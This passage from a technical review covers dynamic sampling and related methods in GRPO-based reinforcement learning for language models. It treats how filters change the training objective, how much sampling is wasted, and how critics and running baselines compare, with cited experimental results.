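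Xiong and colleagues' main test results don't show *DAPO* falling behind on hard problems, although they report that a separate breakdown by prompt difficulty supports their view. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, *DAPO* averaged 45.9% over four sets of maths problems, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with four answers per prompt and 47.6% for the best version of Reinforce-Ada. On the hardest set, 230 competition problems, *DAPO* and that version of Reinforce-Ada both scored 17.5%, and GRPO scored 16.2%. This is only an indirect check, because hard test problems aren't the same as hard training prompts. They had also removed training problems that the base model solved more than 37.5% of the time or failed in all 16 attempts, which left fewer very easy or very hard prompts for the methods to treat differently.

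### Filters that do change the objective

The derivation assumes that discarded groups contribute nothing and that their replacements are fresh, independent draws. A KL penalty breaks the first assumption because it acts on uniform groups too. In the two-prompt example, ordinary GRPO applies the penalty to both prompts equally often. If dynamic sampling drops the whole group, only a quarter of the groups subject to the penalty come from the p = 0.95 prompt. A prompt with p = 0.99 produces a mixed group only 8% of the time, so the penalty would rarely constrain the policy on problems it almost always solves. The same applies to an entropy bonus. Preserving the original objective would require calculating these terms on the discarded groups too.

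Stricter filters also discard groups that have a reward gradient. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps a prompt only if at least half its answers are wrong, and reports that this works significantly better than removing only uniform groups. With eight answers, the p = 0.95 prompt would pass about once in 2,700 groups, so the policy would learn almost nothing from it. Okonkwo and colleagues show that any rule based on the number of correct answers amounts to choosing a different objective, in which some success rates matter more than others. That objective may still be a good choice.

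*ReNCE* also permanently removes prompts with a success rate above 0.8. If that rate were measured from a single group of eight answers, a prompt with a true success rate of 0.5 would have a 3.5% chance of being removed at each visit, and about a 51% chance over 20 visits. *SRPO*'s stricter rule makes mistaken removals rarer, but it also changes which prompts the policy sees later.

Filters for near-ties are harder to classify. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a paper on tool use, proves that removing answers with small advantages changes the expected gradient by at most an amount proportional to the cutoff. The proof doesn't cover filters that remove groups with small reward variance, because GRPO can turn tiny reward differences into large advantages.

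The prompts that replace discarded ones can also skew the training distribution. Koyluoglu describes VCRL, a method that refills the batch from a store of earlier prompts with high reward variance, so those prompts carry more weight in training than they would under random sampling.

Accepting groups in the order they finish favours prompts with short answers, because a group is complete only when its longest answer is. In the earlier example, the software fills a batch of 512 groups from about 614 mixed ones. If 20% of the mixed groups are slow and the software discards the 102 that finish last, slow groups make up only 4% of the batch. Hard problems often have long answers, so the policy would learn less from those problems. Choosing groups in the order the software drew their prompts avoids this bias, but training then has to wait for the slow groups.

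### How the mix of tasks drifts

When a run combines several tasks, the developer normally sets what share of the prompts comes from each. Tasks differ in how often their groups are uniform, so the batch after filtering has different shares. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, write this as

share of kept groups ∝ specified share × fraction of groups that are mixed

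A task's share can therefore rise as the model begins to solve it and fall as the model masters it, even if the developer never changes the settings.

In a November 2026 study, Raj and colleagues trained a multilingual model with 30 billion parameters on English and eight Indian languages. Two runs started from the same checkpoint and used dynamic sampling. One of them added instruction-following in Indian languages, which made up 20.8% of that run's specified mix. Mathematics made up 40.5%, and four other sets of prompts made up the rest. Raj and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the mix the model actually learned from, because the logs they kept don't identify the discarded groups.

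They report that the standard deviation of the rewards was below 0.05 in 44% of all groups for the Indian-language task, but in 39% of the groups whose rewards varied. These figures imply that about 8% of the task's groups were uniform, meaning every answer got the same reward. This low share makes sense because the task gives partial credit, which makes exact ties less likely. If half the mathematics groups were uniform, which is a guess, discarding uniform groups would have left almost as many Indian-language groups as mathematics groups in the batches, despite the settings' two-to-one ratio in favor of mathematics.

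The missing records make the results harder to interpret. This run scored 11 to 27 percentage points higher than the other on four Indian-language tests, but 9 points lower on AIME 2025 and 13 points lower on a programming test. Training on a smaller share of mathematics could have contributed to the lower AIME score, but so could the new rewards, the smaller groups and other changes to the recipe. Recording the number of discarded groups for each task would have taken almost no extra work.

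Plain GRPO has the same drift, because groups whose answers all get the same reward stay in its batches but contribute nothing to the reward update. Dynamic sampling discards these groups, so the drift shows up in which prompts make up the batch.

#### Fixed quotas

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji et al., 2026) corrects the drift by controlling each task's share of the groups that remain after filtering. The method sets a target number of mixed groups for each task, then samples until it reaches the targets or a limit. To reduce the number of sampling rounds, it estimates how often each task produces uniform groups and draws more prompts from tasks that produce them often.

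A quota changes the objective for a whole task in the same way that resampling changes it for one prompt. Suppose two tasks have equal shares of the sampled prompts, and 80% of groups are mixed in the first task and 20% in the second. Without quotas, 80% of the kept groups come from the first task and 20% from the second. Equal quotas make the split even, which quadruples the second task's influence relative to the first. The developer may well want this, but getting each mixed group from the second task requires sampling five groups on average.

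Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of puzzle, each at three difficulty levels. On the worst of these nine tasks, their method's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than GRPO's and 6 points higher than DAPO's. With a seven-billion-parameter model and a mix of mathematics, puzzles and science questions, it beat DAPO on the worst task by 12.6 points and matched DAPO's final score on that task in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3. The method also gives more weight to tasks that score poorly or improve slowly, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the quotas. In the nine-task experiment, putting more emphasis on the worst task lowered average accuracy.

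A quota that gives each task the same number of groups doesn't guarantee equal influence either, because groups from some tasks can move the weights further than groups from others. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others, and that rewards and advantages don't explain the differences. Tasks with large gradients sometimes improved much less than tasks with small ones.

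### The effect of dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO weights prompts by difficulty even without any filter, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without this division, the expected update for a prompt is ∇θ p times the constant (G − 1)/G, so training raises the average success rate. In a very large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives

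E[g] ≈ ∇θ p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇θ (2 arcsin √p)

GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, the success rate on each prompt. A small gain in p has a weight of 2 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a *question-level difficulty bias* in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by answer length. Uniform groups still contribute zero to its update, so dynamic sampling with fresh prompts also only rescales the expected update in Dr. GRPO.

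The table compares the weights that different methods give to the same small gain in success rate p, with the weight at p = 0.5 set to 1. Each method's weight is the same at p and 1 − p.

| Success rate p | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8, with or without *DAPO*'s filter | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, groups of 8, same prompt until mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.19 |
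| 0.05 | 2.29 | 1.33 | 1 | 3.93 |
| 0.01 | 5.03 | 1.41 | 1 | 18.1 |

With groups of eight, the difficulty bias is much milder than the formula for large groups suggests. A prompt with a higher weight can also produce a smaller update. In the earlier example, the p = 0.95 prompt has a higher weight than the p = 0.5 prompt, but its update is only a quarter as large because its success rate is harder to change.

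Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math using their simplified model. Prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would provide 24.7% of the total gradient under GRPO with very large groups, compared with 13.9% without the division. In their simulated training with groups of eight, the figures were 17.0% and 14.3%.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The main difference was that the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers. Removing the division by length could explain this by itself, because that division reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of rewards, and the experiment didn't test the two changes separately, so it provides little evidence about whether the difficulty weighting helps or hurts.

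A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation but set a minimum for the divisor, which limits the influence of groups with nearly equal rewards. Raj and colleagues used a minimum of 0.05 in their run with Indian-language instructions. That minimum has no effect with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, where the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33.

### Amplifying hard prompts

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, want to give hard prompts more weight. They argue that dynamic sampling amplifies the penalties for wrong answers to hard prompts more than the rewards for correct ones. They prove that it multiplies the average advantages by

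1/(1 − p^(G−1)) for correct answers, and 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) for wrong answers

For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. Gan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled instead of making good use of the rare correct ones.

The formulas are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. When p is 0.1, about 48% of wrong answers are in all-wrong groups and have an advantage of zero. Removing these zeros multiplies the average advantage of the remaining wrong answers by 1.92, but it doesn't change the advantage of any answer the software keeps, and the positive and negative advantages in each group still cancel.

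On hard prompts, most of the expected update also comes from the correct answers. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the correct answers provide a fraction 1 − p of the expected update and the wrong answers provide the rest, so the correct ones account for 90% of it when p is 0.1.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also averages over mixed groups only. It compares a correct answer's advantage with √((1 − p)/p), the value it would have in a very large group. The paper proves that the advantage is too small on hard prompts and too large on sufficiently easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the average is 2.09 instead of 3. For p = 0.9, it is 0.45 instead of 0.33, but including the all-correct groups, where the advantage is zero, lowers it to 0.23. The advantage therefore looks too large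 on easy prompts because the zeros are left out, while it is too small on hard prompts because the groups are small.

Gan and colleagues' remedy, DA3PO, doubles the advantages of correct answers in groups where fewer than half the answers are correct. This multiplies a hard prompt's expected update by about 2 − p, or 1.9 when p is 0.1. It therefore does change the objective in favour of hard prompts. They compared it with GRPO and *DAPO* over 200 steps, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths tests.

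| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| *DAPO* | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| DA3PO, correct answers × 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| DA3PO, correct answers × 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| DA3PO, correct answers × 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

The gains over *DAPO* are large, and all three multipliers beat it on both models. With a multiplier of 2, the share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts also rose by about six points, so the higher average didn't come only from repeating solutions the policy was already likely to produce.

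These results support giving more weight to rare correct answers, but they don't confirm the proposed flaw in dynamic sampling. The change could help just as much in ordinary GRPO, where the same correct answers have the same advantages. It also makes the advantages in a group sum to more than zero, which may itself affect training. Doubling every advantage in the hard groups would show whether the benefit comes from the extra weight on hard prompts or from the imbalance between correct and wrong answers.

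## How much sampling is wasted, and how can the waste be cut?

Dynamic sampling can check whether a group is mixed only after the policy has written every answer in it. Getting one mixed group therefore takes more answers, on average, than the group contains. The excess is small for prompts of medium difficulty and very large for prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails.

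### Answers per mixed group

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Suppose the software samples group after group for the same prompt until one is mixed. The average number of groups it needs is 1 divided by that probability, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Each group has G answers, so the expected number of answers per mixed group is

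G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for training robot-control policies, where every rollout is a slow simulated attempt at a task. The table gives the formula's values, which are the same for p and 1 − p. The last column is for a different procedure, which samples one answer at a time and stops once it has at least one correct and one wrong answer.

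| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 10.1 |
| 0.95 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 20.1 |
| 0.99 | 101.5 | 103.6 | 107.7 | 100.0 |

Group size hardly matters in the bottom row, because a policy that is right 99% of the time takes 100 attempts on average to produce its first wrong answer, however the software groups them.

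The formula for the last column follows from the first answer. With probability p it is correct, and the first wrong answer then takes another 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, and the first correct answer takes another 1/p. The total is

1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) derives this formula and applies it to *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, but *DAPO* samples whole groups and replaces uniform ones with new prompts. The number of answers it samples per mixed group is therefore G divided by the average share of mixed groups over the whole training set. At Big-Math's estimated rates, that is about 10 answers for G = 4, 14 for G = 8 and 24 for G = 16. A prompt with p = 0.999 would need about 1,000 answers if the software kept retrying it, but *DAPO* samples only one group for it before moving to another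 prompt.

More sampling is wasted as the policy improves. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that only about 20% of groups were mixed late in the run. At that rate, filling a batch with mixed groups requires sampling five times as many answers as the batch contains. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, the share of answers in uniform groups rose from about 60% to over 80%, so the number of answers needed would have risen from about 2.5 times the batch size to over 5 times.

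### When extra answers take little extra time

Sampling five times as many answers doesn't have to take five times as long. For every new token, a GPU reads the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve all the answers in progress. Adding answers therefore adds little time until the GPU runs out of memory or computing capacity. In a synchronous system, which finishes sampling before it starts training, a few long answers also leave much of that capacity idle. In a simulation by Xu and Ding, most of the attempts in one group finished within 133 seconds, but the slowest took 508 seconds. Extra prompts that start at the same time can use the idle capacity, as *DAPO* argues.

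The time saving disappears if the GPUs are already full, or if the extra prompts have to wait for a second round. It also disappears in an asynchronous system, where the sampler starts new answers while training continues. Such a sampler has little idle time, so generating answers that are later discarded delays usable ones.

Measurements fall between these cases. In *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with eight answers per prompt. *DAPO* sampled three times as many answers per step as GRPO and spent twice as long sampling them, about 500 seconds against 250. Lian measured a smaller overhead of just over 25% per step. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with dynamic sampling, sampling took 156 of the 178 hours.

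### Skipping prompts that were uniform before

Their method, GRESO, uses each prompt's history to decide whether to sample it at all. The software counts z, the number of uniform groups in a row that the prompt has produced most recently. When the prompt comes up again, the software skips it with probability

1 − q^z

where q is an exploration probability. If q is 0.5, the chance of skipping is 50% after one uniform group and 87.5% after three in a row. One mixed group resets z to zero.

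GRESO keeps one value of q for prompts whose answers were all correct and another for prompts whose answers were all wrong. After each step, it lowers a value by one percentage point if there were too many uniform groups of that kind and raises it by one point if there were too few. The targets are 8.3% for all-correct groups and 16.7% for all-wrong groups, which allows more retries of hard prompts. GRESO still discards any uniform groups it samples, as *DAPO* does.

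It also makes the later rounds of sampling smaller. If a batch needs n more mixed groups and a share u of the groups so far were uniform, the next round has 1.25 · n/(1 − u) prompts, capped at the usual number. In the earlier example, where 40% of groups were uniform and the batch was 205 short, the second round would have 427 prompts instead of 512. If the batch were 20 short, the round would have 42. This change needs no prediction, so any system that uses dynamic sampling could adopt it.

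On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRESO cut the total time for 1,000 steps on eight H100 GPUs from 178.0 hours with dynamic sampling to 88.3 hours. Its average score on six maths tests was 57.5%, compared with 57.8% for dynamic sampling. The savings were smaller on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, at 28% and 29% of the total time. The paper also reports that the number of answers sampled up to each method's best checkpoint fell from 13.1 million to 6.3 million on the larger model, and from 11.4 million to 3.4 million with a different training set. Part of that difference may come from one run peaking earlier than the other, so the hours are a fairer comparison because they cover the same number of steps.

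GRESO depends on uniform prompts staying uniform. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that over 90% of the prompts that were uniform in one pass through the data had been uniform in some earlier pass. But when 80% of all groups are uniform, most prompts will have been uniform at some point anyway, so a better test is whether GRESO's predictions work. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of mixed groups fell to about 20% with dynamic sampling and stayed above 70% with GRESO.

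Unlike *DAPO*'s filter, GRESO changes the objective, because it skips some prompts that would have produced mixed groups. Let u now be the chance that one particular prompt's group is uniform. If q stays constant and u is below q, GRESO samples the prompt on average once every (1 − u)/(1 − u/q) times it comes up. For p = 0.9, G = 8 and q = 0.5, that is about once every four times, so the prompt has about a quarter of its normal influence. For p = 0.95, u is 0.66, above q, and the prompt's influence keeps shrinking as training goes on. The real effect is probably milder, since q changes during training and most runs go through the data a limited number of times.

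### Predicting the success rate

A count of uniform groups ignores the difference between a prompt that the policy solved four times out of eight and one that it solved seven times. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, use all the past results to estimate each prompt's success rate. Their method, MoPPS, stores two numbers per prompt, α and β, which act as running counts of correct and wrong answers. Both start at 1. After the policy answers the prompt k times and gets s right, the software sets

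α ← λα + (1 − λ) + s

β ← λβ + (1 − λ) + (k − s)

where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old results fade. The estimated success rate is α/(α + β). Suppose λ is 0.5, and the policy gets two of eight answers right on its first visit and six of eight on its second. The estimate goes from 0.30 to 0.57. If old results didn't fade, it would only reach 0.50.

To choose a batch, the software draws a random success rate for each candidate prompt from its Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and picks the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. The distribution is wide for prompts with few results, so the software sometimes picks them too.

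Qu and colleagues trained two models on the MATH dataset and averaged their scores over five tests.

| Method | 1.5B model | Answers sampled | 7B model | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 48.6% | 737,000 | 59.3% | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0% | 2,933,000 | 62.4% | 1,147,000 |
| MoPPS | 51.8% | 737,000 | 62.2% | 287,000 |

MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling with a quarter as many answers, and with 21% as many on Countdown. The percentage saved in hours would be smaller wherever dynamic sampling uses idle capacity. MoPPS also favours prompts near p = 0.5 more strongly than *DAPO* does, so some of its gain over choosing prompts at random may come from the change in objective.

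The paper proves a limit on the estimate's error, but the limit isn't useful over a long run. After each visit, the error is at most λ times the sum of the previous error and the change in the success rate, plus (1 − λ)/2, plus an allowance for sampling noise. Over many visits this limit settles at 0.5 or more, and a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates is better evidence, and it was above 0.5 across the tasks. Qu and colleagues calculated it for the prompts in the training batches, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions were for the prompts that MoPPS passed over.

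### Stale predictions

A prediction based on old results can be wrong because the policy has changed since. The most harmful mistake is to keep skipping a prompt that was once too hard but has become solvable, since the policy may learn the most from such a prompt. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that about 20% of prompts whose answers had all received the same reward in an earlier pass later produced answers with differing rewards.

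GRESO can be slow to find them. If q is 0.5 and a prompt has failed three times in a row, GRESO retries it after eight passes on average. With 14,000 prompts and 512 per step, that could take more than 200 steps. Adjusting q helps, and in the published run q for hard prompts rose again as the model improved.

MoPPS has a similar weakness, because it updates α and β only for the prompts it selects. If the policy fails all eight attempts on the first visit, α is 1 and β is 9, and the chance of drawing a success rate above 0.4 is only 1%. Both values stay the same until MoPPS selects the prompt again, however much the policy has learned from other prompts. Qu and colleagues also tried a version that measured every prompt's difficulty before training and never updated it. It did well at first, but its accuracy declined later in the run.

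*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIVE, which filters prompts in two steps. It first filters them by their history, much as GRESO does, but gives more weight to prompts whose past answers had high entropy. It then runs the current model over the text of each remaining prompt and measures the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. HIVE samples answers only for the half of these prompts with the higher entropy. The second step takes 0.82 seconds per training step, compared with 147 seconds for sampling, because the model doesn't write any answers.

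One experiment compared HIVE with four other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 1,000 steps. The four included a fixed filter, which removes prompts once, before training, and PCL, which trains a second model to predict prompt difficulty.

| Method | Answers sampled | Total hours | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | 13.1 million | 198.4 | 57.8% |
| Fixed filter | 6.3 million | 111.4 | 51.6% |
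| PCL | 6.3 million | 113.5 | 52.0% |
| GRESO | 6.3 million | 112.3 | 58.6% |
| HIVE | 3.9 million | 85.8 | 59.7% |

The time savings are large, but HIVE's lead in accuracy over dynamic sampling is doubtful. Almost all of it comes from MATH-500, where HIVE's paper reports 93.0% for HIVE, 93.2% for GRESO and 82.9% for dynamic sampling. On the other five tests, HIVE averaged 53.1% and dynamic sampling 52.8%. GRESO's own paper reports 82.2% for GRESO on MATH-500 with the same model and training data.

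HIVE's advantage over GRESO was also largest on this model. On four others, it sampled only 6–19% fewer answers. On a tool-calling task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, dynamic sampling used 5.3 million answers, GRESO 1.4 million and HIVE 1.1 million, and all three scored about 79%.

It isn't obvious why the entropy of a question's wording should reveal whether the model can solve it. A model may be unsure how a question will continue and still be sure of the answer. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested four substitutes for prompt entropy, such as prompt length, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The substitutes scored between 43.6% and 45.1%, compared with 48.8% for prompt entropy and 48.1% for GRESO, which has no second check. The substitutes were therefore worse than having no second check, and prompt entropy was at best slightly better.

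All these histories help only if training uses each prompt in more than one pass. GRESO has no basis for skipping prompts during the first pass, so a run that uses every prompt only once would benefit only from its smaller refill rounds. A second model such as PCL's can assess prompts that the policy has never answered, but it takes extra computation and did worse in this comparison.

### Giving each prompt a different number of answers

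Another way to reduce waste is to keep the prompt and decide during sampling how many answers it needs. In Reinforce-Ada, Xiong and colleagues sample in rounds. In each round, the policy writes a fixed number of answers to every prompt that is still active. A prompt drops out once it has enough correct answers or, in the balanced version, enough correct and enough wrong ones, so hard prompts get more answers. In the experiments, they sampled at most 32 answers per prompt. They then trained on four of them, two correct and two wrong where possible, and used all the answers to calculate the baseline.

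On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the balanced version of Reinforce-Ada averaged 47.6%, about the same as the 47.3% for GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. It sampled roughly 8–10 answers per prompt and trained on a quarter as many as GRPO did. But each step took 290 seconds, compared with 102 for GRPO with four answers per prompt. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the times were 375 and 236 seconds. Each round of sampling waits for its longest answer, and Xiong and colleagues expect an asynchronous version to be much faster. They don't report step times for *DAPO*, so it's unclear whether Reinforce-Ada is faster than dynamic sampling.

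The balanced version needed fewer samples as the policy improved, but the number rose again after about 300 steps because wrong answers had become rare and the software kept sampling to find them. This matches the increase that the sampling formula gives near p = 1. The version that stops after enough correct answers avoided the late rise, but it produced more all-correct groups and scored 46.1%.

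Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers also changes how much each prompt counts. With a baseline of p, the expected update is

½ · (1/(p(1 − p)) − 2) · ∇θ p

which gives a prompt with p = 0.1 about 4.6 times the weight of one with p = 0.5. Xiong and colleagues want to maximise the average of log p, which would make the ratio 5. But the paper's text multiplies the update by another 1/p, to restore a weighting that the selection of four answers supposedly removed. This would raise the ratio to about 23. The pseudocode leaves out the extra factor, so it is closer to the intended objective for hard prompts.

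A third version estimates each prompt's success rate p from past results, as MoPPS does, and makes the number of answers proportional to 1/√p. A prompt with an estimated p of 0.04 gets four times as many answers as one with 0.64. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this version took 128 seconds per step and scored 46.5%, compared with 46.1% for GRPO with eight answers per prompt, which used about the same amount of sampling.

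*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents AERO, a method that starts with eight answers per prompt. If all eight are wrong, it samples two more at a time until one is correct or the batch's budget runs out. The budget averages 16 answers per prompt, and prompts that need fewer leave more for the hard ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, AERO used 48% less computation than GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, and each step took 43% less time. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 47% and 49%. Both methods had the same sampling budget, so much of the saving comes from training on fewer answers, about 4.6 per prompt instead of 16.

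#### AR3PO and old correct answers

AR3PO, a method from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, stops sampling earlier. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and writes four more only if the first four are all wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, this took an average of 5.7 answers per prompt. *DAPO* sampled 24 for each prompt in its batch, 4.2 times as many. The two methods had almost the same average score on four maths tests, 43.1% and 42.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 27.8%, and *DAPO* sampled 3.6 times as many answers as AR3PO.

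The comparison with *DAPO* favors AR3PO because the *DAPO* run always drew 1,536 prompts for a batch of 512. If 40% of groups had uniform rewards, drawing only as many prompts as necessary would take about 13 answers per prompt, and *DAPO* would use 2.3 times as many answers as AR3PO instead of 4.2 times. The measured difference in sampling time was also smaller than 4.2 times, since each step took 500 seconds with *DAPO* and 200 with AR3PO. Plain GRPO took 250.

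Stopping at the first success also doesn't prevent uniform groups on easy prompts. If p is 0.9, the first four answers are all correct 66% of the time, and the software stops there. Eight answers would all be correct 43% of the time. AR3PO generates fewer answers on such prompts, but the model learns from them less often.

For prompts that the policy still fails after eight attempts, AR3PO looks for a correct answer from an earlier step. It puts the old answer in place of one of the wrong ones and recalculates the advantages, so the seven remaining wrong answers get −0.38 each and the old correct one gets +2.65. The old answer came from an earlier policy, so its importance ratio can be extreme. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tried three ways of handling this on Qwen2.5-7B:

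| Use of the old correct answer | Average of four tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on it, with the ratio based on the policy that wrote it | 41.8% | 15.0% |
| Train on it, with the ratio based on the current sampling policy | 42.8% | 19.3% |
| Use it only to calculate the advantages | 43.1% | 18.0% |

The second method is biased because it treats the answer as if the current policy had written it, but the ratio starts at 1 and the update stays moderate. The third trains only on the new wrong answers, making them less likely but not directly reinforcing the correct one. The table has no run that stops early without reusing answers, so it doesn't show how much reuse adds. GRPO scored 42.2%, higher than the first method.

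Reuse had almost no effect in the first 30 steps, when the policy was seeing most prompts for the first time. Later, the software reused an answer for about 10% of prompts, and the share of prompts without any correct answer fell from about 30% to below 20%. The policy had presumably never solved most of the remaining prompts, so there was no old answer to reuse.

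## Can prompts with identical rewards be made to teach something?

Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers all get the same reward, and GRESO tries to avoid generating them. These groups still contain information, since eight correct answers to a prompt suggest that the policy usually solves it. GRPO can't use that information because its baseline is the average of the same eight rewards. Learning from such a group requires something else to compare the answers with. Researchers have tried the prompt's past results, a critic's prediction, a more detailed score and a known correct answer. Some have instead rewarded every answer in an all-correct group and penalised every answer in an all-wrong one.

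### Comparing an answer with the prompt's past results

Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), the method that Xu and Ding propose, samples one answer per prompt and compares its reward with a running estimate of the prompt's success rate. Like MoPPS, it stores two counts for each prompt, α for correct answers and β for wrong ones. After an answer with reward r, which is 0 or 1, the software sets

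α ← ρα + r

β ← ρβ + (1 − r)

where ρ controls how quickly old results fade. The estimated success rate is v = α/(α + β), and the answer's advantage is r − v, with v taken from before the answer. The value of ρ ranges from 0.96 down to 0.875, and it is lower the more the policy has changed since it last answered the prompt. At 0.875, each new result moves the estimate an eighth of the way toward r.

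If the estimate v is 0.9, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9, before normalisation over the whole batch. A run of correct answers therefore still has a small effect on the weights. SPO also samples each prompt with a weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, so a prompt with an estimate of 0 or 1 comes up one-eleventh as often as one with an estimate of 0.5.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems using a Python interpreter. SPO used 2,048 prompts per step with one answer each, and GRPO used 256 prompts with eight answers each. On five competition tests, the most common of 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. Single answers were correct about equally often, 56.0% of the time with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO, and on AIME 2024 SPO did worse, at 74.9% against 77.6%. SPO also used more prompts per step and chose them by a different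 rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its baseline. It doesn't include dynamic sampling either.

In a smaller experiment, removing the running estimate made results much worse, and starting without good initial estimates made training unstable at first and lowered the final score. Getting good initial estimates requires sampling eight answers per prompt before training begins. For a training set as large as *DAPO*'s, that is about 136,000 answers, as many as SPO samples in 66 training steps.

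SPO gets the most learning signal from prompts that the policy sometimes solves. If the policy has failed a prompt every time, v is 0 and another failure has an advantage of 0 before batch normalisation. If the policy solves a prompt 99% of the time, a correct answer has an advantage of only about +0.01. Xu and Ding contrast the large share of GRPO's advantages that are zero with the small share of SPO's that are near zero, but many of SPO's nonzero advantages are too small to matter much.

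Sampling single answers also saves time, because training doesn't have to wait for every answer in a group to finish. In Xu and Ding's simulation of long tasks, SPO collected 24 attempts in 112 seconds, while a group-based method took 486 seconds. But SPO got this speed by starting 48 attempts and keeping the 24 that finished first, which favours tasks with short attempts.

### The return of critics

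A running estimate is useful only for prompts that the policy has already answered. A critic learns from all prompts together, so it can also predict the reward for a new one. GRPO dropped the critic to save memory and computation, but in 2026 several teams that train agents went back to using a critic.

One of them was Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. It trained earlier models with GRPO and GLM-5.2 with PPO and a critic. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), attempts at GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that the team divided them into pieces, which it couldn't easily average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method used in training GLM-5.2. Hou, Li and colleagues gave up groups mainly because, in asynchronous training, a finished attempt has to wait for the slowest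 one in its group while the policy keeps changing. Some environments also allow only one attempt per task. They don't give uniform groups as a reason, but SAO avoids them too because it uses only one attempt per prompt.

SAO needs an accurate critic, because errors in the critic's predictions directly cause errors in the advantage. Hou and colleagues train the critic on a large dataset before reinforcement learning starts, then update it twice for every policy update. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because those layers had made its training unstable. To limit off-policy updates, SAO excludes every token whose importance ratio is outside a set range, whether the update would raise or lower the token's probability.

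The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 attempts per batch. SAO made one attempt at each of 128 tasks, and GRPO made eight attempts at each of 16. With the new clipping rule, SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO scored 93.5% and 27.0%. With ordinary clipping, GRPO collapsed at about step 160, and VAPO, an earlier method with a critic, also collapsed quickly. The new clipping rule was enough to stabilise GRPO, so SAO's critic seems to have improved accuracy more than stability.

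Hou and colleagues also replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards. This worked fairly well but scored far below SAO. The average is a cruder baseline than SPO's, which adjusts to changes in the policy, so the result doesn't show whether a critic beats a good running estimate.

*T1* (2026), a paper on agents that type commands into a computer terminal, gives groups with identical rewards as a reason for using a critic. The team first trained with GRPO, using the same reward and hardware budget. On tasks this hard, most groups had no variation in reward, and the few that did dominated the updates. GRPO also had to attempt each task several times, so each batch covered fewer tasks.

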